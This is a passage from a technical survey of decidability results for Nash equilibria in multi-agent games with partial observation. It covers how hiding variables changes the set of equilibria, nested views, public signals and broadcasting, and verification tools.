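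Restricting players to very simple strategies can still leave a hard problem. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) considers stationary strategies, which depend only on the current position. Deciding whether such an equilibrium meets given payoff constraints is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. The problem becomes easier if the algorithm may return an approximate equilibrium that nearly meets the constraints. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon and Katoen (2026) also rely on bounded memory to check whether a group of agents with partial views can meet a specification when the model's probabilities are uncertain.

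## Choosing what each agent sees, and using the result in practice

The restrictions so far limit the number of agents or the strategies they may use. A designer can often also choose what each agent sees. This choice affects which equilibria exist, and some patterns of visibility make a game decidable even with three or more agents.

### Seeing more never removes an equilibrium

Take two games, G and G′, with the same agents, variables, guarded commands and goals. Every agent in G′ sees at least what it sees in G, and perhaps more. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of G is then also a Nash equilibrium of G′, written NE(G) ⊆ NE(G′). The proof goes as follows:

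1. Take an equilibrium σ of G. In G′ each agent can keep its strategy from σ by ignoring the variables it has gained, and the run stays the same.
2. Suppose σ is not an equilibrium of G′. Then some agent whose goal fails could achieve it by switching strategy while the others keep theirs.
3. That switch leads to a single run. In G the agent can bring about the same run without the extra variables, by replaying its own part.
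4. The agent could therefore have gained in G as well, which contradicts the assumption that σ is an equilibrium there.

The converse is false, because the game with goals p ↔ Xq and p ↔ X¬q has an equilibrium if agent 2 sees p and none if it doesn't. Gutierrez and colleagues also argue more generally that hiding variables must sometimes change the set of equilibria. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide NONEMPTINESS for any game by first making everything visible, and the undecidability theorem rules that out.

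Step 3 requires that agents be free to deviate to any strategy, and the theorem can fail if only memoryless deviations count. Under that restriction, every combination of memoryless strategies in the game between Setter and Guesser is an equilibrium, because Guesser sees only x and cannot count the steps. If another agent displays the step number and Guesser can see it, a memoryless strategy can produce either of the sequences Guesser may need. Whichever of Setter and Guesser is losing can then switch strategies and win, so letting Guesser see the step number removes every equilibrium.

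### Hiding variables as a design tool

The theorem also implies that hiding variables can remove equilibria but cannot create them. A designer can hide a variable from an agent only if it does not appear in the agent's guards or update formulas, since otherwise the module would not be well defined.

The proof also indicates whose view to restrict. Hiding a variable from an agent weakens its ability to block other agents, but not its own deviations. To remove an equilibrium in which agent 1 loses, the designer should therefore hide variables from the agents that block agent 1. In the casino example, hiding the coin from Player removed the unwanted equilibria, in which Casino always lost.

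Hiding variables therefore cannot remove an outcome in which every agent achieves its goal, because the agents don't need to block anyone and each can replay its part of the run whatever it sees. If two bidders both achieve their goals by colluding, the designer has to change the rules or the goals to prevent the collusion.

The method can also remove equilibria that the designer wants to keep. Suppose agent 1 in the p and q game is an intruder and agent 2 is a guard that has to stop it. If the guard sees p, there is an equilibrium in which the intruder fails. If the designer hides p, perhaps to simplify the guard, the game has no equilibrium, and the designer can no longer use equilibrium checking to predict what the agents will do.

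With three agents and ten optional variables for each, a designer has 2³⁰, or more than a billion, ways to choose what they see. The theorem narrows the search. If an unwanted property holds in some equilibrium under one choice, it will also hold in some equilibrium under any choice that shows the agents more. If no equilibrium has a desired property, none will have it if the agents see less. It therefore makes sense to try the two extremes first, showing the agents everything or as little as possible, although only the first is sure to be decidable.

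### A partial test using full visibility

The theorem also has a consequence that the paper does not spell out. An analyst who cannot decide a question about a system with hidden variables can ask it about the same system with every variable visible, where an algorithm exists for any number of agents. The hidden system's equilibria are all among those of the visible one, so some of the answers carry over:

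| Question | Answer with everything visible | Answer with hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| NONEMPTINESS | No | No |
| NONEMPTINESS | Yes | Unknown |
| E-NASH | No | No |
| E-NASH | Yes | Unknown |
| A-NASH | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only because no equilibrium exists |
| A-NASH | No | Unknown |

In the casino with a visible coin, Player's goal holds in every equilibrium, because Player could otherwise achieve it by copying the coin. The test shows that this remains true when the coin is hidden. It cannot show the same for Casino's goal, because that goal fails in some equilibrium when the coin is visible.

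A second test can supply some of the missing "yes" answers. If some run obeys all the agents' rules and satisfies all their goals, that run is the outcome of an equilibrium whatever the agents see. The analyst can check for such a run by testing whether the LTL formula γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ ∧ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ is satisfiable, which takes polynomial space. Adding φ to the conjunction gives a sufficient condition for E-NASH. In the casino, this test finds the runs where both agents win infinitely often, so an equilibrium exists and the "yes" about Player's goal is not vacuous.

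If the problem is undecidable, some games will pass neither test. But a property that holds in every equilibrium under full visibility also holds in every equilibrium when agents see less. The first test's conclusion therefore still holds if information leaks or the analyst has misjudged an agent's view, whereas an exact algorithm's answer might not. A claim that some equilibrium exists still holds if agents see more than the model assumes, but may fail if they see less.

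### Nested views

Visibility is hierarchical if the analyst can rank the agents so that each sees everything the agents below it see. In Reactive Modules, agents always see their own variables, so the top agent in such a ranking sees every variable. If three agents control x, y and z, their views might be {x}, {x, y} and {x, y, z}. The two processes in the undecidability proof do not fit this pattern, because each sees an input that the other cannot.

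Nested views let blockers coordinate without communicating, because each agent can work out what every agent below it has seen and therefore what that agent's strategy will make it do.

Gutierrez and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether hierarchy makes NONEMPTINESS decidable. Berthon and colleagues had already stated that it does in the 2017 conference version of their paper on Strategy Logic, a language for statements about which strategies exist. Their version attaches to each strategy a description of what it can observe. The existence of a Nash equilibrium then becomes a formula with roughly this meaning:

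There are strategies x₁, …, xₙ such that, for every agent i, if some strategy yᵢ would achieve i's goal against the others' strategies, then x₁, …, xₙ already achieve it.

Their algorithm works on formulas in which each strategy uses at least as much information as those introduced before it. The strategies x₁ to xₙ can follow this order, from the least informed agent to the most informed. The deviations y₁ to yₙ break it, because they come last but may use very little information. Berthon and colleagues solve this by giving every deviation full information. This does not change the answer, since seeing more does not help a deviating agent. E-NASH is decidable in the same way, with φ as an extra condition, and so is its dual, A-NASH.

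With k different views, the problem is in (k+1)-EXPTIME, so the running time is at most a tower of k+1 exponentials. Three agents with three nested views give 4-EXPTIME. The height of the tower depends only on the number of different views, so ten agents that share two views between them give 3-EXPTIME.

These bounds apply to a game whose input lists every position and every transition. Three modules with ten freely changeable variables each give 2³⁰ positions, each with 2³⁰ combinations of moves, so listing the transitions would take more than a billion billion entries. Expanding the modules first therefore adds another exponential to the bound. A direct method might avoid this increase, as it does with perfect information, where NONEMPTINESS is in 2EXPTIME even when the input is given as modules.

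Nested views also allow a stronger version of the partial test. The analyst can enlarge the agents' views just enough to make them nested, instead of making everything visible. The resulting game may have fewer equilibria than the fully visible one, and never has more, so the test is more likely to give a "no" to NONEMPTINESS or a "yes" to A-NASH.

Gutierrez and colleagues also conjecture that games without information forks are decidable. The hierarchical theorem of Berthon and colleagues proves this only for nested views. It does not cover a ring of four processes, for example, which has no information fork but whose views are not nested because each process reads different neighbours. The two-agent algorithm does not extend to such systems either, since it relies on one agent playing directly against another.

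### Designing components for an environment with its own goals

Berthon and colleagues apply the same method to a designer who builds several components to work alongside other agents that have their own goals. In the cooperative version, the designer may also propose strategies to the other agents, as long as these form an equilibrium among them. This version is decidable if all the views are nested. In the non-cooperative version, the components must meet their specification in every equilibrium of the other agents. The decidability proof for this version also requires every outside agent to see at least as much as the best-informed component. A designer can meet this condition by assuming that the outside agents see everything, which also protects the design against leaks.

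In this logic, observations belong to strategies, so an agent's view can change during a run. Reactive Modules games do not allow this. One of the paper's examples is an agent that gains access to higher security levels as it works towards a goal. The agent sees more with each new strategy, so the decidability theorem applies. In another example, a controller loses a sensor and has to continue with the rest. The theorem does not apply here because the controller sees less with its later strategy.

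### Public signals

A game may still be decidable when the agents' views are not nested, if whatever they learn about each other is public. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) considers games in which all players receive the same signal after every move. Each player also remembers its own actions, which the others may not see. One of Bouyer's examples is a wireless network in which each device knows its own transmission power and the total load, but not what any other device is doing.

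The main difficulty is working out who has deviated. In a three-player example, player 2 learns from a green signal that player 1 or player 3 has deviated, but not which, so it has to choose a single action that helps to punish either one. The innocent player knows that the other suspect deviated and can adapt its action accordingly.

Bouyer's algorithm turns this problem into a game between two imaginary players, Eve and Adam. Eve proposes moves meant to form an equilibrium, and Adam looks for a profitable deviation. For each real player, the algorithm tracks the positions the game could be in if that player had deviated. A new signal can show that a suspected player did not deviate, and after the first visible deviation the list of suspects can only shrink. Eve has a winning strategy exactly when the original game has an equilibrium with the required results.

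If the goals depend only on the public signals and take a standard form called parity conditions, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists takes at most exponential space in the size of the game graph. In the worst case it takes at least exponential time, even for two players. Bouyer expects the method to extend to yes-or-no goals that depend on hidden events, but does not prove it. If players can receive different signals, the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for three players.

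In the corresponding pattern in Reactive Modules, each agent sees only its own variables and a common set that everyone sees. Bouyer's theorem covers such a system, once it is expanded into a graph, if the goals mention only the common variables. The casino's goals compare the hidden coin with Player's guess, so they do not meet this condition.

### Public actions

A stronger condition is that every agent sees every action. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues show in *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* that this makes E-NASH decidable even if the agents start with different private information. Two histories with different actions look different to everyone, so an agent can be uncertain only about which of finitely many states the system started in, and later moves do not add to this uncertainty.

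Their example is secret sharing. Each agent holds a private piece of a secret, broadcasts messages, and wants to know the whole secret from some point on. An analyst can ask whether an equilibrium exists in which all agents broadcast their pieces truthfully. If so, the algorithm also constructs finite-state strategies.

Belardinelli and colleagues trace the undecidability of the general problem to the combination of two agents with incomparable views, meaning that neither view contains the other, and a third agent who can communicate privately with each of them. Public actions rule out the private communication, and nested views rule out the incomparable views. Their general method is again very slow, and for their full logic, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

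Nested views suit organisations with security clearances and systems where a supervisor can read its subordinates' variables. Public actions suit auctions with open bids and protocols that broadcast every message. A system where pairs of agents exchange private messages may fit neither pattern.

### Software tools

The 2018 paper leaves practical implementations to future work. EVE, a tool that Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge presented in the same year, solves NONEMPTINESS, E-NASH and A-NASH for Reactive Modules games with LTL goals. It assumes that every agent sees every variable, so an analyst can use it for the full-visibility test but not to analyse the game with hidden variables.

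The model checker MCMAS-SLK can handle partial views. Belardinelli and colleagues note that the logic behind it uses observational semantics, in which agents rely on what they observe now rather than what they remember. This is closest to the memoryless case, so it matters here too which deviations count.

### What the analyst has to supply

Before running any of these checks, an analyst has to describe the system with finitely many Boolean variables. A 32-bit number needs 32 of them, and a continuous quantity such as a price or a speed has to be rounded. Coarser rounding reduces the computation needed, but it may merge situations that the agents would treat differently, and the simplified model may then have different equilibria from the original system.

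The analyst also needs an LTL goal for every agent, and an error in one goal can change the answer for the whole system. Many real preferences are matters of degree. The devices in Bouyer's network, for example, weigh bandwidth against energy use. An LTL goal either holds or fails, so it can capture this trade-off only by setting a threshold. Replacing goals with numerical payoffs makes the problem harder. Bouyer shows that when players care about their long-run average payoff, and that payoff depends partly on private actions, it is undecidable whether an equilibrium meets given payoff limits, even for two players with a public signal.

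In the model, an agent either sees a variable exactly or doesn't see it at all. Modelling a noisy or delayed sensor requires extra variables and perhaps an extra agent to produce the errors. The model also assumes that the agents act synchronously and can count the rounds. Berthon and colleagues leave the case of agents without a shared clock to future work.

Strategies have to be deterministic, so the check ignores the options agents gain by randomising. Matching pennies, for example, has an equilibrium if both players choose at random. When the answer to NONEMPTINESS is "no", randomising agents may therefore still have a stable way to behave. Bouyer notes that the existence of an equilibrium is often undecidable once random choices are allowed, so the check cannot easily be extended to cover them.

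Finally, in a Nash equilibrium each agent's strategy is a best response to what the others are actually doing, even if the agent could not observe this. In every equilibrium of the hidden-coin casino, Player's guesses match the coin infinitely often, although Player never sees it. Berthon and colleagues describe a stricter concept, Ramanujam and Simon's locally consistent equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy must be a best response to every combination of the others' strategies that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The hidden-coin casino has no such equilibrium, because all of Casino's strategies look the same to Player and no list of guesses works against them all. The ordinary check may therefore accept outcomes that agents cannot reliably reach if they are unable to agree on a plan beforehand or learn each other's strategies.
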